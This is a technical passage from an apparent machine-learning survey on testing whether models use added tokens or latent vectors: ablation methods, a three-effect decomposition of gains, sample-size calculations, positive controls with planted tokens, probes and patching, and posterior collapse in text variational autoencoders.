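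The simplest test is to remove the tokens. If the loss on every example stays the same, the model uses neither their content nor their presence. A rise in loss is harder to interpret, because it can happen even if the tokens held nothing useful. If the model was fine-tuned for thousands of steps with sixteen vectors after every question, it was never trained in that time to answer without them. Removing them also moves all later tokens sixteen positions earlier than they were in training. Removing other tokens along with the vectors can mislead too. If Guo and colleagues had also removed the start and end markers, the latent vectors would have looked important.

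The blank-token test replaces each added token with the same fixed vector. If the loss doesn't change, the model doesn't need the tokens' content, whether specific or generic. If the loss rises, the cause might be that the blank vector is unlike anything the model saw in training. This can happen even when the blank is the average of the real tokens, as it often is, because an average can differ greatly from the vectors that went into it. For example, the mean of 100 unit vectors at right angles to each other has a length of only 0.1.

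Swapping in tokens from another example avoids this problem because they are real tokens. For a vision model, this means showing an unrelated image. If the loss doesn't change, the model isn't using anything specific to the example, though it may still need what all the tokens have in common. If the loss rises, the model is using the content, but the rise overstates how much the content helps. In the car park example, the right photograph lowers the loss by 1.5 nats compared with no photograph, but swapping it for a wrong one raises the loss by 2.9 nats. The other 1.4 nats come from the model following the wrong photograph.

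Replacing the added tokens with noise of the same mean and standard deviation destroys their content while roughly keeping their scale. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports doing this with Gaussian noise in models that generate latent vectors while they reason about an image, and the answers barely changed on three benchmarks. The result is convincing because noise is a harsh replacement. A large change would have been less informative, since matching the mean and standard deviation doesn't reproduce the correlations between coordinates, and the noise may be very different from what the later layers normally receive. If noise is added to a token instead of replacing it, some of the original content remains, which could be why the loss doesn't change.

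Zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, so there is no reason to expect a zeroed input to be neutral. In a model without bias terms, a zero input has a key of zero, so its attention score is also zero. It still takes a share of attention proportional to $e^0=1$, while its value contributes nothing. Its query is zero too, so it attends evenly to itself and everything before it and picks up an average of their values. From the second layer on, the position is therefore no longer blank. Zeroing the keys and values in every layer prevents this but takes the model further from the conditions it was trained on, which probably lowered the scores that Cheng and colleagues measured with a zeroed cache. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly reports that preserving performance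 required keeping more parts of a model when the other parts were zeroed than when they were replaced with averages.

The last test keeps the added tokens in the sequence but stops all later positions from attending to them, so the position numbers don't change. Comparing the result with plain removal shows how much damage the shifted positions did. Blocking attention still changes the balance of attention weights. If the added tokens had 30% of the weight, the remaining weights grow by 43% to sum to 1, and the model may not have been trained with such a balance either.

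### Separating lost information from damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why these tests can disagree so much. Replacing part of a model's computation can hurt performance by deleting information about the input and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed model may treat one input as another, or it may respond incoherently to a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

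Their solution follows from a simple argument. Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes everything that the original said about it. If zeros raise the loss by 0.5 and some other constant raises it by 0.1, the constant gives away no more about the input than the zeros do, so the extra 0.4 must come from spoofing. The fairest measure is therefore the constant that does the least harm:

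$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X,a),\,M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the normal output, $M(X,a)$ the output with $a$ in place of the original value, and $\mathcal L$ the loss that measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson prove that no other input-independent replacement, fixed or random, can give a lower expected loss. In practice they start from the average value and improve it by gradient descent.

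Researchers tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that it has to complete with the right one of two names. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant caused a rise in loss that was 11.1% of the rise with zeros, 17.7% of the rise with a value from a random other input and 33.0% of the rise with the average. The replacement values therefore caused most of the damage measured by the usual tests. These components were attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which are parts of the model itself, so the proportions could be quite different for inserted tokens.

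By the same argument, one harmless replacement can be stronger evidence than several harmful ones. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports tests that skipped the latent vectors, replaced them with noise or set them to zero. Some of these changes lowered accuracy, but at least one always left it roughly normal. This is good evidence that the models didn't need the vectors' content, because every change removed it.

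A tester who tries many replacements and reports the best one will sometimes pick a lucky result, so they need separate examples for choosing the replacement and for the final measurement. A trained constant can also work as a learned prompt that improves the model on the task in general, because sixteen vectors of 4,096 numbers each provide 65,536 trainable numbers. The constant can't carry information about which car is in the photograph, but it could make up for generic content that the model relied on.

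It also helps to check how unusual a replacement is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of interventions often push internal states outside the model's natural distribution. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a check for this. It estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of normal activations and computes the distance

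$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

of a replacement $a$ from them, with a default warning above 2. That threshold needs care with long vectors. For a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions the typical distance is about $\sqrt d$, which is 64 when $d$ is 4,096, so even ordinary tokens would trigger the warning. Comparing the replacements' distances with those of real tokens left out of the estimate is safer.

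### Dividing the gain into three effects

Comparing the model with the matched control run shows how training with added tokens changed the rest of the model. Tests on a single checkpoint don't show this. The table gives four invented losses, all measured on the same test examples.

| Model | Added tokens at test time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Matched control run | None | 2.00 |
| Trained with added tokens | Removed | 2.10 |
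| Trained with added tokens | Swapped | 1.97 |
| Trained with added tokens | Right | 1.96 |

The total gain is the control's loss minus the loss of the trained model with the right tokens. It splits into a training effect, a presence effect and a content effect:

$$\underbrace{L_{\text{control}}-L_{\text{right}}}_{\text{total gain}}=\underbrace{L_{\text{control}}-L_{\text{removed}}}_{\text{training effect}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{swapped}}}_{\text{presence effect}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{swapped}}-L_{\text{right}}}_{\text{content effect}}$$

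With these numbers, $0.04=-0.10+0.13+0.01$. Removing the tokens raises the loss by 0.14, but only 0.01 of that rise depends on whether the tokens belong to the right example. Someone who only removed the tokens would see just the total and conclude that the model relies heavily on them.

The three effects always add up to the total because the intermediate losses cancel, but each effect may not cleanly measure what its name suggests. Suppose the unfamiliar gap in the input accounts for 0.08 of the 2.10 loss after removal. Without that 0.08, the loss would be 2.02, the training effect −0.02 and the presence effect 0.05. The sum of these two effects is 0.03 either way, so it is more reliable than either effect alone. Leaving out the added tokens in a small share of the training examples would make the gap familiar and the split more trustworthy, but it would also change the training run slightly.

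Testing with blank tokens can split the presence effect further. If they also gave a loss of 1.97, the model would only need the positions filled, as with an inert delimiter. A loss of 2.08 would suggest that it needs the generic content of the real tokens, unless the blank vector itself raised the loss.

The training effect can be positive, which means the tokens helped the model learn, though it may not need them afterwards. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues for something similar in a chess model that didn't rely on the specific content of its latent thoughts.

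The training effect and the total gain compare two separate training runs, so they also include variation between random seeds. Training with more seeds reduces this error, but adding test examples doesn't.

### How many examples the tests need

The presence and content effects compare one checkpoint with itself, so the tester can subtract the two losses example by example. If these differences have a standard deviation $s$ over $n$ examples, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt n$. An effect of size $\delta$ reaches two standard errors when

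$$n=\left(\frac{2s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

For $s=0.3$ nats and $\delta=0.01$, this gives 3,600 examples. Detecting the presence effect of 0.13 in the table would take only 22. With 100 examples, effects below 0.06 would be indistinguishable from noise.

Even 3,600 examples is on the low side for a test. If the true effect is 0.01, the measured effect will be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. Detecting it with 80% probability takes about 7,000 examples.

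Pairing greatly reduces the number of examples needed, because subtracting the two losses cancels out differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. Comparing the right tokens on one set of examples with swapped tokens on another would take 180,000 examples per set for the same 0.01 difference to reach two standard errors. The examples should also be independent. Fifty tokens from one answer don't count as fifty examples, because their losses tend to rise and fall together.

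A mean improvement of 0.01 nats can occur because every answer improves slightly, or because one answer in a hundred improves by a full nat and the rest don't change. In the second case the model does use its added tokens, but only on a few questions. A plot of the individual differences distinguishes the two cases. To show that a model ignores its tokens, the tester should also report the largest effect that the data still allow. A measured effect of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.03 is compatible with a content effect several times larger than the one in the table.

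### When every example has the same added tokens

Swapping added tokens between examples can't show whether a model uses pause tokens or rows of dots. Every example has the same ones, so the swap changes neither the input nor the loss. The model could still be doing useful computation at those positions, as Brauer and colleagues found with filler tokens.

As a substitute, the tester stops the added tokens from attending to the question. This means setting the attention score from each added position to each question position to minus infinity in every layer, which makes the attention weight zero. The added tokens are still present, and the answer can still attend to them and to the question, but the model can no longer use the added tokens to compute anything about the question. The resulting rise in loss replaces the content effect in the formula.

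The test works only if the block stops the added tokens from attending to any position from the start of the question onward, except one another. If a phrase such as "Answer:" stands between the question and the added tokens, its hidden states already contain some information about the question, which the added tokens could get by attending to that phrase. When the added tokens come before the question, the test is unnecessary, because a language model's positions never attend to later ones.

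An unchanged loss rules out useful computation about the question at those positions. A higher loss is harder to interpret, because the blocked tokens have little to attend to and may end up in unusual states. A less disruptive test lets them process a different question, then copies the resulting keys and values into the example under test. These states are realistic, but they can still mislead the model because they come from a different question.

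*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a swap of this kind in image generators. The text of the template around a prompt doesn't change, but its encoded tokens take on some information from the prompt. Using the encoded template from another prompt left the object in the picture essentially unchanged. When the generator Qwen-Image used one averaged encoded template for all prompts, its pictures had a median similarity of 0.99 to the normal ones and a mean of 0.93. A few failures, in which the object changed or disappeared, lowered the mean but barely affected the median.

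### A positive control with a planted answer

If all these tests show that a model ignores its added tokens, the set-up may be at fault. A bug might discard the vectors, the vectors might have the wrong scale, or the trainable weights might be in the wrong layers. To check the set-up with a positive control, the tester puts the answer in the added token and trains as usual. In the car park example, a vector that stands for "red" would replace the photograph's vectors. The loss should fall from 1.6 to near zero, and swapping the planted vectors afterwards should change the answers to match. If neither happens, we can't conclude anything about the photographs from the original negative result.

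The positive control checks whether the model can learn to read anything at all from that position, while the plain-text run described earlier checks whether the content is useful. The planted answer should therefore pass through the same encoder and adapter as the real content wherever possible.

A planted answer is an unusually strong signal, so a model that learns to use it may still be unable to learn a weak one. In the toy model, an added input reaches half its final weight at $t\approx4.6$ when $c=1$ and at $t\approx34.5$ when $c=0.1$. A less reliable planted token makes the test stricter. If the token names the right colour 40% of the time and one of the other four colours the rest of the time, the best possible gain is only 0.10 nats. Lowering the reliability until the model stops learning shows the weakest signal the set-up can detect.

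In *LoRA Users Beware*, a later version of the study by Sekhsaria and colleagues mentioned earlier, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) show how readily a model can learn from a planted token. They used LoRA with ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64 to fine-tune models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on four text classification datasets. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training examples of one class, then tested each model on text with and without these tokens.

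In one experiment, researchers put a single date at a random place in every training example of one class, then put one in every test example of both classes. A model fine-tuned without planted dates assigned 14,003 of the 25,000 test examples to class 0 and 10,997 to class 1. The model assigned 24,686 examples (98.7%) to class 0 when the date had marked that class in training, and 24,488 (98.0%) to class 1 when the date had marked class 1. These models used rank 64.

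The effect varied far more in their other measurements, which compared accuracy on a test set containing the class markers with accuracy on a clean one. When half of the chosen class's film reviews contained many dates and the adapter had rank 1, the gap was 20.14 points for the smallest model and 0.95 for Llama-3-8B. A small gap doesn't prove that a model ignored the dates, because a model that already classifies almost every review correctly has little accuracy to gain from a marker. Putting the marker in examples of the wrong class, as in the experiment with the class counts, tests more clearly whether the model uses it.

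*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of all weights is affected too. A 3-billion-parameter model showed a gap of 14.79 points, compared with 8.64 with a rank-1 adapter. The training loss looked normal throughout. The rank-1 results are the most useful for someone running a positive control, because they suggest that even a very small adapter has enough capacity to learn from a planted token. But dates and country names are ordinary text, which a pretrained model can already read. A vector from an unfamiliar source is harder to learn from, so these results don't guarantee that a control with such vectors will succeed.

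The study also shows a limitation of the three-effect formula. Only one class contained dates, so any date identified the class. Replacing one date with another would probably have changed the output little, so the content effect would have been near zero even though the token decided the output. In such cases, the formula counts the information towards the presence effect. Planting a different token for each class avoids this.

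### Attention weights, probes and patching

Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest using attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention spreads over the tokens, as a warning sign that a model relies on planted tokens. In the smallest model, entropy for examples with planted tokens was less than 95% of the entropy for examples without them. In one published pair of reviews, it was about 6.90 with planted dates and 7.60 without. But the review without dates is also much longer, and longer texts allow higher entropy. Attention spread evenly over 150 tokens has an entropy of 7.2 bits, compared with 8.0 bits over 250 tokens, so length may explain part of the difference between the reviews.

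A more basic limitation of attention weights is that they don't reliably show whether a model uses a token's content. A token can attract attention even when its content doesn't matter, as an inert delimiter can. A model can also use an added token that the answer tokens hardly attend to, because an early layer may have copied its content to a word in the question, and the answer tokens may get it from there. When the answer tokens do attend to an added token, they may be retrieving information about the question that earlier layers copied into it.

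A linear probe is a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, for example to predict the car's colour. If it succeeds, a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates is enough to recover the colour. This is unsurprising at the image positions, because the encoder put the colour there. Success at the position that produces the answer is more informative, because if the question doesn't reveal the colour, some layer must have moved it there from the photograph. The model may still not use it. For example, if a hidden state has two coordinates, and one encodes the colour but the output depends only on the other, the probe would be right every time, yet changing the colour would have no effect on the answer.

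A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either. For example, if the colour is red when two coordinates have the same sign and blue when their signs differ, a linear probe may do no better than chance, although a network with one more layer could recover the colour easily.

Activation patching goes further than either method because it changes the computation. The tester copies an internal state from one example into another and checks whether the answer changes to match. For example, if replacing the states from a photograph of a red car with those from a photograph of a blue car changes the colour in the answer from red to blue, those states can affect the output. This is stronger evidence of use than a probe gives, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews several known weaknesses. Patching only some directions of a hidden state can change the answer through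 a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use, although researchers disagree about how often this happens. The measured effect also includes interactions between the original and patched states, which grow as the two become less alike.

Patching can also underestimate an effect. Later layers sometimes compensate for a change in an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. Patching at too late a layer can also miss the effect. If information about the colour has already reached the final position by layer 10, patching the photograph's positions from layer 11 on will do nothing, even though the model used the photograph. Patching at several depths guards against this second error, and replacing the whole added token at the input avoids it.

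## Text autoencoders whose decoder ignores the latent variable

The best-known case of an ignored input predates today's language models. A variational autoencoder (VAE) for text compresses a sentence into a short vector $z$, the latent variable, and trains a language model to reproduce the sentence with the help of $z$. Here $z$ is the added token, and it contains information about the text the model must predict, much like the planted answer in a positive control. Yet the model often learns to ignore it. Most experiments used small recurrent networks trained from scratch, so their numbers don't apply directly to fine-tuning.

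### The model and its objective

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built a VAE from two LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text one word at a time. The encoder reads the whole sentence $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each coordinate of $z$. These define a normal distribution $q(z\mid x)$, the approximate posterior, from which training draws a random $z$. The decoder is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each word from the words before it as well as from $z$:

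$$p(x\mid z)=\prod_t p(x_t\mid x_{<t},z).$$

During training, the decoder receives the true previous words. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) describes a version that appends $z$ to the decoder's input at every word. Without $z$, the decoder is an ordinary language model.

To generate new sentences, the user draws $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, which is usually a standard normal. This works only if the encoder's vectors look like draws from the prior, so the objective penalises the difference. Training maximises

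$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}[\ln p(x\mid z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

a lower bound on $\ln p(x)$ known as the ELBO. The first term is the reconstruction loss with its sign reversed. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\left[\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]=\frac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\ln\sigma_i^2-1\right),$$

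where the last expression holds for this encoder and a standard normal prior. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A coordinate with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$ costs 0.82 nats. One with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ costs nothing, but if it has those values for every sentence, it is pure noise. In posterior collapse, the encoder gives these values for every coordinate and every sentence, and the decoder ignores $z$.

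### How the decoder comes to ignore the latent variable

Like the toy model, the decoder first learns to use its ordinary input, because the untrained encoder puts almost no usable information into $z$. Because $z$ is drawn at random, it also disturbs the decoder's hidden state, and Bowman and colleagues note that LSTMs are sensitive to such small disturbances. Reducing the influence of $z$ therefore lowers the loss.

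The encoder's reconstruction gradient passes through the decoder's use of $z$, so it shrinks as the decoder uses $z$ less. The gradient of the KL term doesn't depend on the decoder. Its derivatives are $\mu_i$ with respect to the mean and $\sigma_i-1/\sigma_i$ with respect to the standard deviation, and both are zero only at $\mu_i=0$ and $\sigma_i=1$. Once the reconstruction gradient is weak enough, the KL term moves the encoder's output to the prior. At that point $z$ is noise, and using it can't improve the decoder's predictions.

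Bowman and colleagues measured how little $z$ helped a strong decoder on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. An ordinary language model had a test loss of 100 nats per sentence. Their VAE had a loss of 101, made up of a reconstruction loss of 99 and a KL term of 2, so $z$ lowered the reconstruction loss by one nat but added two nats of KL. They also tried a decoder that saw no previous words. Its loss was 135 without $z$ and 125 with it, including a KL term of 15, so $z$ lowered the reconstruction loss by 25 nats.

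A general limit lies behind these numbers. Averaged over sentences, the KL term splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information $z$ carries about the sentence $x$. Knowing $z$ can lower the loss of a perfect language model by at most $I(x;z)$, and the KL term is always at least that large, so a perfect decoder can't gain from $z$ overall. Real decoders are imperfect, so $z$ may still help them.

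### The encoder lags behind the decoder

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, studied how the collapse unfolds during training. They started from another form of the same objective:

$$\mathcal L=\ln p(x)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the model's true posterior, given by Bayes' rule from the decoder and the prior. If the decoder's predictions depend on $z$, the true posterior varies between sentences, and the encoder has to match it. Collapse can therefore be partial in two ways. In model collapse, the true posterior equals the prior, so the decoder ignores $z$. In inference collapse, the encoder's output equals the prior, so $z$ carries no information about the sentence.

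To see which came first, they generated 20,000 sequences of ten symbols and trained a VAE whose $z$ was a single number, which let them compute the true posterior numerically. They then plotted 500 sequences, with the mean of the true posterior on the horizontal axis and the encoder's mean on the vertical axis. All the points began near the origin but soon spread out horizontally, which means the decoder had begun to depend on $z$ while the encoder still gave nearly the same mean for every sequence. Later the points returned to the origin.

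In this experiment, the decoder started to use $z$ but then stopped because the encoder didn't keep up with the changing true posterior. The second form of the objective explains why, since the mismatch between the two posteriors can shrink either if the encoder moves towards the true posterior or if the decoder stops depending on $z$, which makes the true posterior equal to the prior.

The remedy is to train the encoder more. Before each decoder update, He and colleagues updated the encoder alone until the objective stopped improving, which usually took 30 to 100 steps. They returned to normal training once the mutual information on validation data stopped rising, typically within five epochs. On the synthetic data, the points then moved to the diagonal, where the two means agree.

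They also tested the method on Yahoo and Yelp texts. The table gives the estimated loss in nats per text, the KL term and the mutual information (MI), averaged over five runs. The warm-up baseline gradually raises the weight of the KL penalty over ten epochs.

| Training | Yahoo loss | KL | MI | Yelp loss | KL | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without $z$ | 328.0 | – | – | 358.1 | – | – |
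| Basic VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VAE with warm-up | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 356.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Extra updates and warm-up | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 355.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The extra updates prevented collapse on both datasets, but on Yahoo the VAE trained with them beat the plain language model only when warm-up was also used. Training took 2.2 times as long as for a basic VAE on Yahoo and 3.7 times as long on Yelp.

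Raising the encoder's learning rate did not replace the need for extra encoder updates. On Yelp, the model still collapsed when the encoder's rate was two or four times the decoder's. At six times, it collapsed with a much worse loss of 390.3, and from eight times upwards the KL term exploded. In single runs, the KL term rose from 1.1 with ten encoder updates per decoder step to 3.6 with thirty.

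### Other remedies

KL warm-up, which Bowman and colleagues introduced, starts the penalty's weight at zero and raises it to one, so at first the encoder can put information into $z$ without penalty. In their runs the KL term rose quickly, fell sharply as the weight increased, and then recovered slowly. The result depends on the schedule. The ten-epoch warm-up in the table failed, but when He and colleagues spread the warm-up over 100,000 steps on Yahoo, the model kept a KL term of 4.3 and reached a loss of 327.5. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) reports that without warm-up the KL term vanished within the first few iterations. With warm-up, it still collapsed unless the weight stopped rising once the product of weight and KL had peaked. Stopping there keeps the weight permanently below one, so the model no longer optimises the original objective.

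Word dropout weakens the decoder by replacing some of the previous words in its input with a marker for unknown words. The missing information then has to come from $z$. Bowman and colleagues used a word dropout rate of 75% on a large collection of novels. Ordinary dropout on the word embeddings didn't make their model use $z$. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) says that warm-up normally needs either word dropout or early stopping to work.

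Researchers can also choose a weaker decoder architecture, such as a convolutional network instead of an LSTM. More recently, *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) removed the decoder's access to previous words altogether and moved the sequential structure into the latent variables. Weakening the decoder usually makes the language model worse. Bowman and colleagues' inputless decoder used $z$ heavily, but its loss was 125, compared with 100 for the ordinary language model.

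Another group of methods sets a minimum for the KL term. Free bits replaces each coordinate's KL with $\max(\lambda,\mathrm{KL}_i)$, so reducing it below $\lambda$ doesn't lower the loss. The δ-VAE restricts the encoder's means and variances so that the KL can't fall below a chosen value.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away*, obtained a minimum by rescaling the encoder's means. Since $\sigma^2-\ln\sigma^2$ is never below 1, the average KL satisfies

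$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}]\ge\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\mathrm{Var}[\mu_i]+\mathbb E[\mu_i]^2\right).$$

Applying batch normalisation with a fixed scale $\gamma$ to the encoder's means holds the variance of each coordinate at $\gamma^2$ across a batch, so the KL is at least $n\gamma^2/2$. With 32 coordinates and $\gamma=0.6$, this minimum is 5.8 nats, close to the 6.2 measured on Yahoo. Unlike a minimum on the KL alone, the method forces the means to differ between sentences. It added about 4% to the training time.

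The next table compares the remedies on Yahoo. The slow warm-up result is from He and colleagues, and the other rows are from a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, which includes some results from earlier work. The convolutional result is an upper bound on the loss, so it looks somewhat worse than it should beside the others.

| Remedy | How it works | Loss | KL | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up over 120,000 steps | Delays the penalty | 327.5 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
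| Convolutional decoder | Weakens the decoder | ≤332.1 | 10.0 | – |
| Free bits | Removes the reward for a low KL | 331.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| δ-VAE | Restricts the encoder's output | 330.7 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Batch-normalised encoder | Spreads out the encoder's means | 326.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Free bits, pretrained encoder | Gives the encoder a head start | 326.2 | 8.1 | 6.8 |

Training the encoder first as part of an autoencoder without a penalty (last row) lowered the loss with free bits by almost five nats, which supports He and colleagues' view that a lagging encoder is a large part of the problem. A minimum on the KL isn't enough by itself, because a text decoder also has the previous words and can leave an active coordinate of $z$ unused. This is an exception to the argument in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) that forcing the coordinates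 of $z$ to be active in a standard VAE necessarily improves reconstruction, because the output can depend on $z$ only through the decoder.

### When a non-zero KL term misleads

If the KL term is zero, $z$ carries no information about the sentence, but this can also happen when the KL term is positive. The δ-VAE, for example, had a KL of 3.2 and mutual information of 0.0. If the encoder gives $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=1$ for every sentence, each coordinate has a KL of 0.5 nats, but $z$ is unrelated to the sentence. All of the KL then comes from the gap between $q(z)$ and the prior. He et al. saw this on Yelp, where the KL term rose during warm-up while the mutual information stayed small. With free bits on Yahoo, raising the minimum KL from 4 to 5 increased the measured KL from 4.1 to 5.7 but lowered the mutual information from 3.8 to 2.0.

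Mutual information is a better measure, but it too depends only on the encoder. It shows that $z$ contains information about the sentence, which the decoder might still ignore. In an ordinary VAE, the penalty tends to remove content that the decoder doesn't use, so mutual information that remains at the end of training is indirect evidence of use. This doesn't hold for a batch-normalised encoder, which has to spread out its means whatever the decoder does. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment of Yelp reviews from the encoder's means. With 100 labelled examples, its accuracy was 88.8% for their model and 66.1% for a basic VAE. Like any probe of $z$, the classifier doesn't show whether the decoder uses it.

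The direct test is to give the decoder the $z$ of another sentence and measure the content effect on the reconstruction loss. He and colleagues' published figures allow a rougher test, because the negative ELBO minus the KL term is the reconstruction loss. On Yahoo, this loss is $329.8-5.6=324.2$ nats for the model with extra encoder updates and 329.1 for the collapsed one. The two models differ only in how they were trained, so the gap of 4.9 nats is good evidence that the first model's decoder used $z$.

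Neither a low nor a high total loss reliably indicates whether the decoder uses $z$. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) compared two image models with an autoregressive decoder. Their losses were almost equal, at 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but the share of decoder capacity devoted to $z$ differed by a factor of 6.2. Standard quality scores can even improve with collapse. In Zhu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, a nearly collapsed model scored 10.23 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference reply, while their batch-normalised model scored 8.64. In one published example, all three replies sampled from the nearly collapsed model were "yeah".

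### Optimisation failure or a flaw in the objective

He et al. describe collapse as a local optimum that training falls into although better solutions exist. Their results support this when both models use warm-up. The models trained with extra encoder updates used $z$ and reached a lower (better) negative ELBO on test data than those trained without them, so basic training had missed a better solution. The values were 328.4 against 328.8 on Yahoo, and 357.2 against 358.1 on Yelp.

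Without warm-up, the Yahoo results show the opposite. The collapsed model had a better ELBO (329.1 against 329.8), even though its estimated loss on the text was worse (329.0 against 328.2). Using $z$ reduced reconstruction loss by 4.9 nats but added 5.6 nats of KL. On Yelp, it reduced reconstruction loss by 4.0 nats and added 3.4 nats of KL.

The second form of the objective explains the disagreement on Yahoo. The ELBO includes a penalty for any mismatch between the encoder and the true posterior. A collapsed model has no mismatch, because both equal the prior, but a model that uses $z$ is penalized for every imperfection of its encoder. On Yahoo the negative ELBO exceeded the estimated loss by 1.6 nats for the model that used $z$ and by 0.1 for the collapsed one, which was enough to reverse the ranking.

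Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, go further and argue that collapse is "not merely an optimization failure". They studied decoders that output a continuous signal with fixed noise, and a model of a single number is enough to show the idea. Let $x$ have mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The encoder outputs mean $ax$ and standard deviation 1, and the decoder predicts $bz$ with noise variance $v$. Apart from a constant, the loss is

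$$\frac{1}{2v}\left[s^2(1-ab)^2+b^2\right]+\frac12a^2s^2.$$

At the collapsed solution $a=b=0$, the matrix of second derivatives is

$$\begin{pmatrix}s^2&-s^2/v\\-s^2/v&1/v\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{with determinant } \frac{s^2}{v}\left(1-\frac{s^2}{v}\right).$$

If $v$ is greater than $s^2$, the determinant is positive and collapse is a local minimum, but if $v$ is smaller, it is a saddle point. Li and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for nonlinear networks, with the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix in place of $s^2$. Multiplying the KL term by a weight $\beta$ has the same effect as multiplying $v$ by $\beta$. On small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, they predicted a threshold of 23.78, and the measured KL fell to zero at about that value. A text decoder outputs words and can read the previous ones, so the formula doesn't apply to it without changes.

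*The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) examines a robot controller whose training objective rules out using $z$. The controller predicts 100 successive actions from camera images and joint positions, with a $z$ meant to capture differences in style between human demonstrations. Its KL weight is 10, so one nat of information adds 10 to the loss, while the whole reconstruction error is about 0.09. Even eliminating that error would not offset the added loss, so better optimisation would not help. Kang replaced the sampled $z$ with zeros, a blank-token test, and found that $z$ had done little to improve reconstruction at any positive KL weight tried on the original tasks. The test can detect a useful $z$, as it did on another task with a lower KL weight.

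In the original study of this controller, removing the encoder cut the success rate from 35.3% to 2%. In Kang's repeat with the original images and ten pairs of runs, the encoder raised success by 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.0 to 13.6. The controller always sets $z$ to zero when it is in use, so any benefit from the encoder would have to come from its effect on training.

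Demisse's theory is consistent with both explanations. It compares the reconstruction gradient on $\sigma_i$ with the size of the KL penalty's gradient, $|1/\sigma_i-\sigma_i|$. Both shrink as $\sigma_i$ approaches 1, and collapse is stable if the reconstruction gradient shrinks faster, which Demisse expects with autoregressive decoders. Demisse proposes adding less noise to $z$ than the amount used to calculate the penalty. On a binary version of the MNIST digits, this cut the number of collapsed coordinates from 16 to 1, but the penalty then no longer accounts for all the information that the decoder receives. The experiments used only images.

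Other researchers look for the cause in the model's structure. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) treats identifiability as the key property: different values of $z$ should lead to different outputs. An autoregressive decoder that ignores $z$ violates this requirement.

The evidence doesn't point to a single cause of collapse for every model. For Kang's controller, the objective alone is enough to explain it. For the LSTMs on Yahoo and Yelp, solutions that use $z$ can score better, but by less than one nat in more than 300, so a small lag in the encoder or a slightly too rapid warm-up can determine whether the decoder uses $z$.

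Recent text VAEs built on pretrained language models use a very small KL penalty. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses Llama 3.2 models with a KL weight of 0.00001 and free bits of 2 nats, and *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) uses Qwen3-1.7B with a weight of 0.01. At the smaller weight, a KL of 100 nats adds only 0.001 to the loss. This removes most of the pressure on the encoder to discard information, but the decoder can still predict from the previous words, so a test with swapped latent vectors is still needed.

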